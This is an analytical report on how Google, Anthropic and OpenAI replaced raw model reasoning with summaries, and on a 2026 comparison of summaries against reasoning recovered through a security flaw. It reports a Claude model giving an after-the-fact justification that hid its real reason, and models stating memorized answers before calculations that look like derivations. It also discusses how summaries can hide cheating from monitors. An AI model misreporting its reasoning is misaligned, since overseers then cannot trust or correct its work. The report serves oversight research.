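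Kambhampati defended summaries on different grounds, arguing that raw traces are overrated. He said DeepSeek-R1 had produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple planning problem, and doubted that most users could make sense of such text. He and his co-authors also point to experiments in which models trained on false reasoning traces with correct answers learned to solve problems about as well as models trained on carefully prepared traces. If so, a trace that reads like human reasoning may not explain how the model got its answer.

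This objection about chain-of-thought faithfulness carries less weight against what the protesters were doing with the traces. If a trace shows the model assuming that a date is in American format, the developer can specify the format, run the prompt again and see whether the answer changes. If a trace contains a criticism of the developer's code, the developer can look at the code. Because the developer can check the trace independently in both cases, it only has to be right often enough to be worth reading. The objection is stronger against people who took the thoughts as a record of what Gemini "truly" believed, and some of the protesters wrote in those terms.

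### Whether the summaries made the model worse

Some developers believed that Gemini's answers had become worse, as well as its visible thoughts. A few suspected that the model was now reasoning in summary form. Kilpatrick replied that the summary was "purely cosmetic", since the model still reasoned with its full thoughts on every query and Google produced the summary afterward. He also pointed out that the API had not returned raw thoughts for months, so the model did not need to display its reasoning to use it.

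This is convincing as far as a single answer goes, and it matches Anthropic's description of its own summarizer.

The developers may still have noticed a real decline with a different cause. On May 6, two weeks before the summaries arrived, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and automatically redirected requests for the admired March version to it. Kilpatrick acknowledged many reports that the May version was worse at certain tasks. An occasional user could have encountered the weaker model and the summaries at about the same time and blamed the summaries for the decline. Developers could also have got worse results from an unchanged model because they could no longer see how to fix their prompts.

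Google's answer may not fully address one complaint. A user in *Massive Regression* had been splitting tasks into two prompts and found that the second no longer worked. The user said the model lacked the exact information from the first round of thinking because the summary had left it out. If AI Studio had previously passed the visible thoughts to the next turn, or if people had been copying them across by hand, replacing them with a summary would affect the second answer even though it could not affect the first.

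The poster gave no example, so it is hard to know what went wrong. At the time, Google's Kilpatrick recommended thought signatures, encrypted versions of the reasoning that software can send back with the next request. But these would not have helped in an ordinary two-step conversation, because for Gemini 2.5 Google returns them only when the request gives the model functions to call. Gemini 3 models may return them with any part of a response, which makes it easier for the model to continue from earlier reasoning, though the user still cannot read it.

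### How far the thread can be trusted

These developers had read both raw thoughts and summaries from the same family of models, often for the same kind of work, which very few people outside the AI companies have been able to do. Their accounts are specific and agree on the main point, that the summaries left out the details needed to find out what had gone wrong. Google's staff accepted this within days, and their concession is probably the strongest evidence in the thread because they could see both texts and had reason to defend the product.

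The thread is much less useful for estimating how common any of this was. The 105 replies cannot show what share of developers relied on raw thoughts, because people who are content with a change rarely join a thread called "Massive Regression", and several of the angriest contributors posted more than once. Google did not publish usage figures for AI Studio or the app. One protester reported finding no developer who liked the summaries, but few would be expected among replies to an unpopular announcement.

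The developers saw raw thoughts before May 20 and summaries after it, generally of different responses, so their comparison of the two was loose. Rerunning an old prompt would not have solved this, because the model generates a new trace each time. The posts mostly describe summaries from memory, with few quotations, and hardly any show a trace next to its own summary.

This matters most for the charge that summaries were often wrong. An omission is fairly easy to notice without the trace. If the summary of three minutes of work is only "I'm analyzing the request", it has obviously left something out. Showing that a summary is distorted requires knowing what the trace contained. The developer who made the charge did not post a trace, and may have inferred the errors from summaries that did not match the final answers. But an accurate summary can also differ from the final answer if the model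 later reaches a different conclusion.

One early poster mentioned a workaround that recovered the raw thoughts, but would not describe it for fear that Google would block it. If it worked, a few users could have matched raw thoughts with their summaries. A dozen such pairs would have been better evidence of whether the summaries distorted the thoughts than everything else in the thread.

We can conclude fairly confidently from the thread that Gemini's summaries in May 2025 left out much of what developers needed for debugging. We can't use it to estimate how much of what the summaries did say was supported by the raw thoughts.

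### What Google did next

The product manager had promised in *Massive Regression* that Google would give developers early notice if it was switching anything, and would publish guidelines on the stability of its models once the finished versions of Gemini 2.5 came out.

Google did improve how it notified developers of model changes. The May 6 redirect had taken effect when the new model was released. On June 5, Google announced that it would redirect that model on June 26, three weeks later. In January 2026 it began to label some models with their lifecycle stage and a retirement timetable. The length of notice has varied since. Users of Gemini 2.0 Flash got more than three months' warning of its shutdown, and users of the Gemini 3 Pro preview got 11 days. These notices all concern the replacement or retirement of models, so they do not show whether Google would warn developers before another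 change to how much of the reasoning they can see.

A smaller change of that kind may already have occurred. In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a developer reported that summaries for the Gemini 3 Pro preview had suddenly stopped arriving through one type of API request but still arrived through another. This could have been an ordinary fault. Google Cloud's *Pensando*, the Portuguese edition of its guide to thinking, now warns customers that the model may answer some requests without thinking, and that their software must handle responses without thoughts.

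There is no sign that Google ever restored raw thoughts. Its API release notes up to April 2026, which run past the launch of Gemini 3, do not mention their return. This is weak evidence on its own, because the notes did not mention their removal either. The product guides are better evidence. According to the API guide, the API outputs only the summary for Gemini 3. The guide *Pensando*, whose list of models includes Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon, describes summaries for Gemini 2.5 and all newer models but no setting that returns the raw text.

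In the English edition, Google Cloud tells customers that they can view the "full thinking process" in Agent Studio, its tool for trying out prompts. Further down the page, it explains that the Agent Studio panel shows the model's summarized thought process. A customer who read only the first passage might well believe the panel showed the raw thoughts.

Google's API guide now advises developers who get an unexpected response to analyze the thought summaries carefully to see how the model broke down the task and reached its conclusion, a job that Google staff had admitted the summaries did badly. The summaries may have become good enough for this. In Google Cloud's sample, Gemini solves x² + 4x + 4 = 0, and the summary of more than 300 words includes the methods the model considered, a pair of numbers that did not work, and several checks of the result. This is far more informative than the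 commentary that developers complained about in 2025.

Google also chose the sample, and its equation is so easy that a summarizer has little to leave out. A 20,000-token trace with one bad assumption in the middle would be hard to summarize faithfully. Google does not print the raw thoughts beside the sample, so a reader cannot tell whether "My gut tells me to try factoring" came from the model that solved the equation or the one that wrote the summary.

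## Claude 4 extended thinking: text that may be raw or summarized

Readers of Claude 4's reasoning text could not be sure whether it was raw or summarized, whereas readers of the reasoning text from Gemini 2.5 or OpenAI's o-series know that a summarizer wrote it. Anthropic released the first two Claude 4 models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, on May 22, 2025, two days after Google replaced Gemini's raw thoughts with summaries. Anthropic stated in its launch material that users would see most of the reasoning exactly as the model had generated it, but stated in its API documentation that customers would receive a summary.

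### Two accounts at launch

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a mode called extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the company always showed Sonnet 3.7's raw chain of thought except in extreme cases of harmful content.

In the same card, Anthropic writes that for the new models it chose "to summarize lengthier thought processes using an additional, smaller model". Only around 5% of thought processes were long enough to trigger this, so users would see the rest in full. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude 4*, gives the same figure.

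Both documents also mention a Developer Mode that always provides the full text. The card describes it as opt-in, while the launch post says developers have to contact Anthropic's sales team for access and presents the mode as a tool for "advanced prompt engineering".

The API documentation was different from the start. In *Updated Anthropic model comparison table*, a post from launch week, Willison quoted Anthropic's guide for developers moving to Claude 4, which said that the API "returns a summary of Claude's full thinking process", with no mention of length or of 5%. By October 2025, Anthropic's guide to extended thinking had a table contrasting Sonnet 3.7 ("Returns full thinking output") with the Claude 4 models ("Returns summarized thinking"). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, resells Claude and includes the same contrast in *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

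Anthropic did not soon correct either account. The company revised the Claude 4 system card in July and September 2025, fixing some formatting and a set of wrong test results, but the revised *System Card* (Anthropic, 2025) still has the 5% paragraph, word for word.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic explained the change only briefly, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025): "We've made this update to preserve visibility for users while better securing our models." The API guide adds that summaries keep the full benefit of thinking "while preventing misuse", but does not specify the misuse. A draft of the launch post also mentioned protecting Anthropic's "competitive advantages", according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s new Claude 4 AI models can reason over many steps* (2025). The published post omits that phrase and presents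 the summaries only as a way to condense lengthy text.

The phrases "securing our models" and "competitive advantages" both suggest that Anthropic, like OpenAI, wanted to stop competitors from training on its models' reasoning. Summarizing only the longest 5% of thought processes would protect the reasoning on the hardest problems, which is probably the most valuable to a competitor, but leave the rest open to copying. Summarizing everything would give much more protection, so the stated reasons fit the API documentation somewhat better than they fit the launch post. This is weak evidence about what the software did.

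### The terms in the API guide

In the October 2025 guide, Anthropic told developers that "the first few lines of thinking output are more verbose" and said this detail was particularly helpful for prompt engineering. This is close to what some of the Gemini protesters wanted, because they had used the opening of the raw thoughts to catch misread prompts. A detailed opening could serve that purpose even if the rest is brief, but it would not help developers catch a wrong assumption that the model makes halfway through.

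The guide also says that summarization adds little delay, so the text can stream to the user while the model is still thinking. A summarizer that works this way has to describe the early part of a trace before the later part exists. It may therefore leave out a passing remark that later decides the answer, and by then the user has already read past that part of the summary.

Anthropic's API guide says that a different model writes the summary, but Haiku 4.5 appears to be at least one exception. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 says that "a second instance of Claude Haiku 4.5" writes it, and the guide listed Haiku 4.5 as a supported model at the time. The discrepancy is minor, but it shows that the guide's general statements may not be exact for every model it lists.

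Willison found it frustrating, as he had with o1, that customers pay for the full reasoning. Anthropic does not, however, charge for writing the summary. According to the current pricing rules in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, each response includes a field with the number of raw reasoning tokens the model generated. In the sample, it is 312 of 348 output tokens. Customers can therefore see how much reasoning they paid for, but not whether the model worked on the problem or repeated itself.

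The October guide also warned that "summarization behavior is subject to change". Anthropic could replace the summarizer or rewrite its instructions without changing the Claude model, and the guide's sample responses don't identify the summarizer or its version. A measurement of summary fidelity from one month therefore might not hold the next. The warning was still in the guide in April 2026 but is no longer among the terms in the current version.

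### Whether both accounts can be true

The launch post may have described the Claude app, while the guide described the API. Both statements would be accurate if the app showed short thought processes unchanged and the API always summarized. The launch post was for a general audience, and its statement that most thought processes are short enough "to display in full" seems to refer to what users see on a screen.

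The system card makes this less likely. Immediately after giving the 5% figure, it directs developers who need every thought process in full to Developer Mode, and developers mostly use the API. If the API had summarized everything, the figure would have misled those developers. Neither the card nor the launch post limits the figure to one product.

A better explanation comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published that September. It says that Anthropic summarizes thought processes "if they extend beyond a certain point", after which the user no longer sees the raw text. A long thought process would then begin as raw text and turn into a summary partway through. That would explain the verbose first lines in the API guide. It would also explain the 5%, because a short thought process would end before the summarizer took over. The guide's statement that the API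 "returns a summary" would then be imprecise, since only the later part of long thought processes would be summarized.

The word "few" is the weak point of this explanation. If the summarizer takes over after a few lines, 95% of Claude's thought processes must be no longer than that, which is possible if most people use extended thinking for easy questions. But the guide suggests allowing 16,000 tokens or more for complex tasks, and a model that uses even a tenth of that will write far more than a few lines. Either the summarizer took over later than the guide implies, or easy questions greatly outnumbered the tasks for which Anthropic recommended the feature.

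The guide also says that the billed token count "will not match" the number of tokens the customer sees. But if Anthropic passed short thought processes through unchanged, the two counts should have matched for those. Willison read the sentence as a warning that the counts might differ, which may be all Anthropic meant.

In 2025, the system most likely switched from raw to summarized text partway through a chain of thought. Anthropic described this switch in two system cards, and it explains an otherwise odd detail in the guide. Anthropic has not published where the switch happened or confirmed that the app and the API worked the same way.

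Even if the 5% figure is accurate, it is easy to misread because it counts thought processes, not text. Suppose Claude produces 95 thought processes of 300 tokens each and five of 10,000 tokens each, and the summarizer takes over after 500 tokens. Users would see 95% of the thought processes in full, but the summarizer would replace 47,500 of the 78,500 tokens of reasoning, or about 61%. These lengths are invented, but any mix of many short thought processes and a few very long ones gives a similar result. Someone who uses Claude only for hard problems might find that nearly every thought process they read is partly summarized.

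### From "the vast majority" to "never"

Anthropic's descriptions changed over the next year and a half, as the table shows.

| Date | Document | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude 4 launch post and system card | The full text about 95% of the time |
| May 2025 | API guide to moving to Claude 4 | A summary |
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 system card | The full text in "the vast majority" of cases |
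| October 2025 | Haiku 4.5 system card | The full text "in the vast majority of cases" |
| October 2025 | API guide | A summary with more verbose first lines |
| April 2026 | API guide | A summary, or nothing by default on the two newest models |
| Current | API guide | "Never the raw chain of thought", and nothing by default on most models |

In the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, a user of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 asked why these models' chains of thought seemed fully reported and completely legible. One reader quoted the 5% figure and guessed that Anthropic still showed most chains of thought raw. Another replied that the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 no longer included that statement, and thought it likely that Anthropic now summarized more of the reasoning, or all of it. The first reader became less confident but would have been slightly surprised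 if Anthropic had changed this without saying so, given how open it had been until then.

Other readers tried to judge from the output whether the reasoning was raw or summarized. One doubted that it was summarized because it appeared in real time, but Anthropic designed its summaries to stream with little delay, so summarized text could appear that quickly too. The reasoning's natural style is not much better as evidence. A good summary would read naturally, but according to one of the readers, the raw reasoning of Sonnet 3.7 had also been much more readable than that of o1.

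A third clue was a social media post in which the summarizer had apparently refused to summarize an erotic role-play. The readers doubted that this reasoning was long enough to trigger a summary, and one suggested that unsafe content might also trigger one. If so, some traces were summarized because of their content rather than their length. The evidence is a single secondhand screenshot or quotation, so it supports little more than a suspicion.

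According to Anthropic's current guide, the text in an API response's thinking block (the part that holds the reasoning) is always a summary, and no setting returns the raw chain of thought. The guide covers newer models as well as Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, whose system cards it contradicts unless Anthropic has changed how it serves those two models since 2025. The sample code in *Extended thinking*, Anthropic's page for older models, also prints the returned text under the label "Thinking summary".

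The word "never" also makes it harder to interpret the verbose first lines, which the current guide still mentions for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. These lines would be raw text according to the Sonnet 4.5 card's account. But if the text is never raw, they must be an unusually detailed summary, and a developer who quotes them as Claude's own words would be misquoting Claude.

### Summaries, silence and progress updates

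Customers now choose what they see with a setting called "display". The value "summarized" returns a summary, and "omitted" returns an empty thinking block. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, "omitted" was the default on only two models, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It is now also the default on every later model, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic says the answer can start arriving sooner with this default because the server does not have to send a summary first. Anthropic charges the same for both settings.

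An empty block has no coverage, like the empty summaries that Raina and colleagues received from GPT-5.4, but here the cause is a documented setting that the customer can change. Nobody will mistake an empty block for a complete record. However, because the block is empty by default, a developer who does not know about the setting will collect no reasoning text.

Full access has also become harder to find. In April 2026, the guide still directed customers who, "in rare cases," needed the full output of Claude 4 models to the sales team. It no longer used the name Developer Mode, and neither did the October 2025 guide. These guides don't state what full access costs or who qualifies for it.

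As a workaround, developers had asked Claude to write out its internal reasoning in its answer, although such an account is a new text and need not match the trace. On several recent models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.2, Anthropic may now refuse these requests, in which case the response carries the label "reasoning_extraction".

A third value of the setting, "updates", is in beta testing. When some Claude models use tools, they write short notes between actions to tell the person watching what they have just found and what they will do next. With "updates", the customer receives a summary of each note, but not the original note or the reasoning.

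With "summarized", the customer gets summaries of Claude's reasoning and of its progress updates in identical blocks, and Anthropic states that they cannot be told apart. Claude writes progress updates for an audience, so they might sound more confident or more orderly than the reasoning they follow. A reader who mistakes a summarized update for summarized reasoning could conclude that the model had no doubts, when it had only left them out of the update.

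### What users thought they were reading

In June 2026, programmers on the forum Hacker News discussed an article about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a post titled *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output*, which received 208 points. The article's author had concluded that the text on the screen was only a summary of the thinking that drove the model's actions, and complained that the language in Anthropic's documentation was "awfully indirect".

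Many commenters were unimpressed. Several said that this had long been common knowledge, and one pointed out that the author had highlighted the bold heading "summarized thinking" and that the first sentence under it explains the matter clearly. The API guide is indeed clear, but a user who had instead read Anthropic's launch post, or its system cards for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, would have had good reason to believe that the text was usually raw.

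Other comments show how uncertain users were. One person used OpenAI's models in a different coding tool that "always shows what it is thinking", and asked whether that was also a summary. OpenAI's API returns reasoning text only as summaries. Another had assumed that the thinking was an explanation the model made up when asked afterward how it had reached its answer. A third believed that Anthropic had begun summarizing with Opus 4.6 and that its Sonnet models were unaffected, although the API guide had described summaries for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 since launch.

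The article's goal was to track the quality of Claude's reasoning over time and detect any decline. Summaries are poorly suited to this because text that becomes vaguer from one month to the next could mean that the model is reasoning less carefully or that Anthropic has changed the summarizer.

One commenter gave an example of hidden reasoning making a mistake harder to catch. Opus 4.8 had written a new feature as a separate and needlessly complex module. When asked why, it said the team could later deploy the module independently, which nobody had requested. It took much more prompting to get what the commenter considered the real reason, which was that Claude had misread a line someone added to the project's instruction file as a ban on extending the existing module. The commenter believed they would have caught the mistake immediately if they could have inspected the thinking.

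That is plausible, since a model that reads an instruction as a ban will often write so in its trace. But the second explanation could have been invented after the fact like the first, though the line in the file makes it more credible. It is also unclear whether a better summary, or any summary, would have helped. The API default for Opus 4.8 is "omitted", and the commenter did not describe what Claude Code had displayed.

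Another user reported seeing the summarizer's own words in place of Claude's reasoning. According to the text, the summarizer had received the guidelines and "the current rewritten thinking" but not the "next thinking" it was supposed to rewrite. If the report is genuine, the summarizer works through the trace in pieces and receives its own earlier output along with each new piece. The message was also an extreme distortion, because it was shown as Claude's thoughts but had no basis in the trace, and the user noticed only because it was so obviously out of place.

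### Why an unlabeled mixture is worse than a summary

Anthropic kept the API's response format the same when it moved from Sonnet 3.7 to Claude 4, so that customers could switch easily. Raw reasoning from Sonnet 3.7 and summarized reasoning from Claude 4 both arrive in a block of type "thinking", in a field of the same name. A program written to display or analyze raw reasoning would therefore have kept working when it received summaries, and nothing in the data would have labeled them as such.

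It is hard to tell from the content whether the text is raw or summarized. In the current guide, a sample summary for a question about the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 starts with "Use Euclidean algorithm", then gives three lines of arithmetic and the result. A reader could easily mistake it for a raw trace, and it may be close to one.

Not knowing whether the text is raw or summarized matters most when the text does not mention something, such as cheating on a test. The reader cannot tell whether the summarizer left it out or the raw chain of thought never included it.

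In a hypothetical test, a researcher plants a hint in 100 questions, and 50 of Claude's 100 traces mention it. The summarizer drops half of the mentions it encounters. If Anthropic summarizes every trace, 75 texts will not mention the hint, and 25 of these, or one in three, will come from traces that did. If Anthropic summarizes a random 5% of traces, that share falls to about one in 40. The researcher sees the same kind of text in both cases, and needs to know Anthropic's rule for summarizing to judge how likely it is that a trace left out the hint when the text does.

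The 5% case is also too optimistic because Anthropic summarized the longest traces, which have the most room for a stray remark, rather than a random sample. Switching from raw text to a summary partway through a trace would add another bias. The user would see early thoughts word for word and later ones only if the summarizer kept them, so Claude might seem frank at the start of a problem and guarded toward the end. Similarly, it might seem more open about easy questions than about hard ones. Researchers who treat Claude's output as raw could report either pattern as a fact about the model.

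A text made up entirely of summaries is easier to interpret. Readers know that they shouldn't treat any sentence as a quotation, and that a thought's absence from the summary is only weak evidence that it was absent from the raw reasoning. In this respect the current rule, under which the API never returns raw text, improves on the two accounts of 2025, even though it gives users less to read.

Anthropic could have marked where the summarizer took over without revealing any more of the reasoning. Its API already uses a separate block type, "redacted_thinking", when its safety systems withhold part of a trace, so the customer at least learns that something is missing. With a similar marker for summaries, readers would have known which sentences they could quote as raw reasoning, and after what point something missing from the text might still have been in the raw reasoning.

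## A 2026 comparison of summaries with recovered reasoning

Gemini's protesters and Claude's users mostly had to judge summaries without seeing the reasoning behind them. In August 2026, researchers published a comparison of summaries with the hidden reasoning for 33 answers by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They recovered the reasoning through a security flaw, which they reported to the providers and could no longer use afterwards. The comparison takes up a few pages of the appendix to a paper on another subject, and the researchers call its results incidental, but it is still the only known study that compares these companies' summaries with the reasoning they describe.

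### How the researchers compared the texts

The problems came from the two versions of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Each version had 15 problems. The researchers used one trace per problem and kept it only if the recovered text's length in tokens was within 5% of the number of reasoning tokens the provider billed. This left 18 traces from Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

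An AI judge and Claude Code then flagged pairs in which the summary seemed to depart from the trace. The researchers also read every pair themselves. Some of the changes they found are only a few words long, and an automatic judge could easily miss them.

The length filter removes recoveries that stopped early or ran too long, but it may also have skewed the sample. If the researchers tried all 30 problems, they discarded 12 traces from Opus and 15 from GPT. Long traces are probably harder to recover completely, so the remaining traces may come mostly from easier problems, where a summarizer has less to leave out.

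The researchers did not break the texts into statements, so they have no figures for coverage or support. They also don't report how many of the 33 summaries contained an error. They mention a "considerable number" of unfaithful summaries in their discussion, but describe only three from this sample in the appendix.

### Five times as much reasoning as summary

On a separate set of problems from the programming contest website Codeforces, the hidden reasoning of Claude models was about five times as long as the summary. This is probably the most reliable number in the study, because it compares billed reasoning tokens with the length of the summary and does not depend on the recovered text. Any customer who can request summaries could check it.

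A summary a fifth as long as the trace may cover more or less than 20% of its distinct steps. If the model tried the same calculation four times, a short summary could still report every distinct step. A summary of the same length made up of generalities could report almost none. The length ratio also varies by problem, and in one of the AIME examples the summary is about as long as the trace.

### A guess without its question mark

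Problem 12 of the first exam asks about points in the plane x + y + z = 75 that satisfy

x − yz < y − zx < z − xy.

These points form three separate regions, only one of which has a finite area. The area has the form a√b, and the contestant has to give a + b.

Opus 4.8 starts its trace with "Answer is 510. Let me verify." It factors the inequalities into (x − y)(1 + z) < 0 and (y − z)(1 + x) < 0. It then tentatively gives the area as 225√3/2 from memory and writes "Let me recall." When recall fails, the model goes on to "compute properly" and finds that the region is a triangle with corners at (−1, −1, 77), (−1, 38, 38) and (25, 25, 25) and an area of 507√3. Since 507 + 3 = 510, this matches the answer at the top of the trace.

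The summary reports most of this accurately. It begins with "I'm verifying the answer", which shows that the model already had one, and it gives the same factored inequalities, corners and final area. But between the inequalities and the corners, it presents the half-remembered value as the region's area. It omits the question mark, the model's attempt to recall the value and its decision to compute the area properly.

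The guess was wrong, because the problem requires a whole number times a square root, and 225√3/2 does not have that form. The summary therefore gives two different areas for one region without explaining why. A reader who notices might think the model miscalculated the area and then corrected it, but the first value was a guess.

The summary states a guess as a fact, a kind of distortion that the experiments on scientific and medical sentences gave reason to expect. It did little harm here because the correct area follows a few sentences later. In a debugging task, the rest of the summary might not contradict the guess, and the reader would then have no reason to doubt it.

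### A check that looks like a derivation

The second example is problem 6 of the second exam. A circle of radius 6 touches a circle of radius 15 from the inside, and the contestant must find the area of a certain rectangle drawn in the smaller circle. The area is a fraction m/n, and the answer is m + n. Opus 4.8 again has the answer before it starts working on the problem.

| Recovered trace | Summary |
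|---|---|
| "The answer is 293." | "The answer is 293." |
| "Let me verify by computing." | (nothing) |
| "Set up coordinates." | "Let me set up coordinates" |
| Puts the larger circle's center at the origin, with B at (15, 0), A at (9, 0) and C at (−15, 0) | The same |
| Puts D at (9, 12) and checks that 9² + 12² = 225 | Puts D at (9, 12) |
| Sets the areas of two triangles equal and finds x = 2y | The same |
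| Finds an area of 288/5, so m + n = 293 | The same |

The researchers describe the change as "Let me verify by computing" becoming "Let me set up coordinates". In a line-by-line comparison, this looks more like an omission, because the summarizer dropped one sentence and rewrote the next in smoother English.

The summary kept almost everything else, so coverage in this example must be close to 100%. The missing sentence explained that the model started with an answer and then checked it with the calculation. Without that sentence, the calculation looks like the source of the answer.

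The summary still opens with the answer. But people often put the conclusion first in a summary, whatever order they worked in, so a reader could easily take "The answer is 293" as a headline for the derivation that follows.

### How often the answer came first

In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it. The researchers report that 8 of the 9 summaries also gave the answer first, the exception being the problem about the circles.

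The count is hard to interpret because that summary also begins with the answer. If the test is only whether the answer comes first, all nine summaries appear to pass. A stricter test is whether the reader can tell that the model had the answer before it calculated anything. The summary for the circles fails this test, and the one for the plane passes because it mentions verifying. The researchers do not say how many of the others kept a similar phrase, so more than one could fail the stricter test.

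The paper's main text has a more serious case. Problem 14 of the first exam asks for the smallest possible sum of the distances from a point to the five corners of a pentagon. In the recovered reasoning, Opus 4.8 starts with "This is a known AIME problem. Answer 60." It then tries several times to remember more, at one point attributing the problem to the 2019 exam. The summary opens with the model applying the law of cosines to the pentagon and soon finding "a pattern emerging with these side lengths". Its opening omits both the answer and the remark that the problem was familiar.

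The pentagon example cannot be the ninth case, because the researchers identify that case as the circles problem. The pentagon trace may have failed the length filter, or its summary may give the answer further down but still before deriving it. Adding the pentagon to the count to get two in ten would be wrong, because the researchers presumably chose this example for being unfaithful.

### Why the model knew the answers

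The most likely reason for these early answers is that Opus 4.8 had seen them in training. In its system card for the earlier Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers had stayed in the training data despite its efforts to remove them. The card prints a striking example. Opus 4.5 has to find a probability and add the numerator to the denominator. Its working leads to 27,903/32,768, and it writes

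27,903 + 32,768 = 237.

The sum is actually 60,671, but 237 is the correct answer to the problem. The model had subtracted the empty set twice. Without that mistake, its fraction would have been 27,904/32,768, which reduces to 109/128, and 109 + 128 is 237. Opus 4.5 did not reach 237 by reasoning, and Anthropic concludes that it had probably memorized the answer.

Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on the 2025 exam, and Anthropic was concerned that training data had inflated that score too. According to Microsoft, which sells access to Opus 4.8, the model's training cutoff was January 2026. Students sat the exam about 11 months before that, so the solutions had plenty of time to spread online. This doesn't prove that Opus 4.8 memorized the nine answers, but the line "This is a known AIME problem" is hard to explain otherwise.

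When a trace starts with the answer, the calculation below it may have played no part in producing that answer, which raises a question about chain-of-thought faithfulness. The calculation may also have been a real check that would have caught a faulty memory. A summary can't settle the question, but it can make readers aware of it, as the plane problem's summary does and the circle problem's mostly does not.

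The figure of 9 in 18 is weak evidence about other kinds of work. When a programmer asks about a new bug, the answer is not in the training data, so the model cannot recite it. The summarizer's handling of early answers might still be informative, because models also commit to a conclusion early for other reasons, such as a suggestion in the prompt.

### A summary with no mathematics in it

The GPT-5.6 Sol example comes from problem 7 of the first exam. The letters A to L are randomly grouped into six pairs. The two letters in each pair, put in alphabetical order, make a word, and the six words are listed alphabetically. The contestant has to find the probability that the last word contains G.

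GPT-5.6 Sol divides the problem into two cases. If G is the second letter of the last word, the first letter must be F, and the letters A to E must pair with H to L, which can happen in 5! = 120 ways. If G is the first letter, it has five possible partners with 360 arrangements each, or 1,800 in total. The probability is therefore 1,920/10,395, which reduces to 128/693, so the answer, numerator plus denominator, is 821. The trace ends with a few notes on how to present the solution.

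The summary, headed "Formulating steps", covers only those notes.

| Recovered trace | Summary |
|---|---|
| The cases, the count of 1,920, the fraction 128/693 and the answer 821 | (nothing) |
| "User asks step by step." | The user wants a step-by-step approach, which is "a great way to clarify things" |
| "means compare first; unique first" | "focusing on unique words first" |
| "Let's formulate no extraneous." | "not including any extraneous details" |

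The summary covers none of the mathematics, so it would not show a student how the model counted the pairs or help a developer find out why the model got a similar problem wrong.

The summary also contains inaccuracies about the part of the trace it covers. It includes the opinion that working step by step is a great way to clarify things, which does not appear in the trace. The third row seems to show a misreading. The model's note probably means that alphabetical order depends on the words' first letters, which are all different. The summary turns this into a plan to start with "unique words", which makes no sense as a step in the solution. It reads well, though, so the mistake would be hard to spot without the trace.

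### Rough notes and smooth prose

The two texts also differ greatly in style. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons in notes that omit many verbs and articles. One line of its arithmetic ends "gcd no. m+n821." The summary uses complete, friendly sentences and ends with "Let's dive into this task!"

Someone who read only the summary would conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol reasons in clear English. The researchers found hard-to-read reasoning more often in GPT models than in Claude or Gemini. They also print a trace from the older GPT-5 that opens with "We need need comply". The Opus trace about the circles is also terse, but a reader who knows some geometry can follow it, so its summary gives a fairer impression of the original.

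The researchers argue that unfaithful summaries can "launder" illegible reasoning. Their example of illegible reasoning is the GPT-5 trace, but they print no summary beside it, so their only evidence that a summary can hide illegibility is the pair about the letters.

OpenAI, by contrast, finds that its models' reasoning is "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". The two views are partly compatible. A patient reader who can see the problem can work out what most of the notes about the letters mean, and the numbers in them are correct. A monitor looking for signs of cheating may need only one clear remark. The researchers also selected their examples without measuring legibility across a larger set, so they have not shown that OpenAI is wrong.

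Readers can't always understand raw reasoning, though. People evaluating GPT-5 often found the word "marinade" in its traces and could not work out what it meant. A summarizer has to copy such a word, leave it out or guess its meaning. Copying it would look odd in a polished summary but would show readers that something was unclear, while a guess would look fine even if it were wrong.

This makes it hard for summaries to be both readable and faithful. A faithful summary should be unclear where the trace is unclear, or at least indicate that the interpretation is uncertain, but the summary of the letters problem does neither.

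### What one case in nine can show

The samples are very small, so the failure rate is uncertain. If the circle problem is the one failure among nine summaries, the observed rate is 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 48%.

Even that range holds only if the nine traces are a random sample of the ones we care about. They come from one model and one exam, and they all passed the length filter, so the uncertainty about Opus 4.8's summaries of, say, a long programming session is greater. The researchers do not give a rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. They describe one bad summary among 15 pairs, without saying whether the other 14 were good.

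One clear example is enough to show that OpenAI's system can return a summary that leaves out all the mathematics, and that Anthropic's can state a guess as a fact. The examples can't show how often customers should expect either problem.

### The recovered text is not the original

The examples also depend on the accuracy of the recovered text. The researchers had no original to check it against and acknowledge that they could not fully verify the wording. A matching length is reassuring, but some of the words could still be wrong. The 5% margin also allows for 50 missing or extra tokens in a trace of 1,000, and "Let me verify by computing" is only about five tokens long.

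The three examples are not equally exposed to this problem:

- In the letters problem, a few wrong words would make no difference. The recovered text contains a whole solution with the correct result, and the summary contains none of it.
- In the plane problem, the question mark alone would be weak evidence, but the trace also has "Let me recall" and the decision to compute properly. All of these would have to be recovery errors for the value not to have been a guess.
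- In the circle problem, everything rests on one short sentence. It fits its surroundings, since a calculation that follows a stated answer is naturally a check, but this is the example in which a recovery error would matter most.

OpenAI gave METR, an outside group that tests advanced AI models, access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought for an evaluation (METR, 2026). Someone with such access could run the same 15 problems and compare the summaries with the raw chains of thought directly, although new runs would produce new traces.

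### No test of what a provider would want to hide

The study used contest mathematics problems, which are unlikely to provoke insults, dangerous instructions or thoughts about deceiving the user. It therefore does not show whether the summaries sanitize such content.

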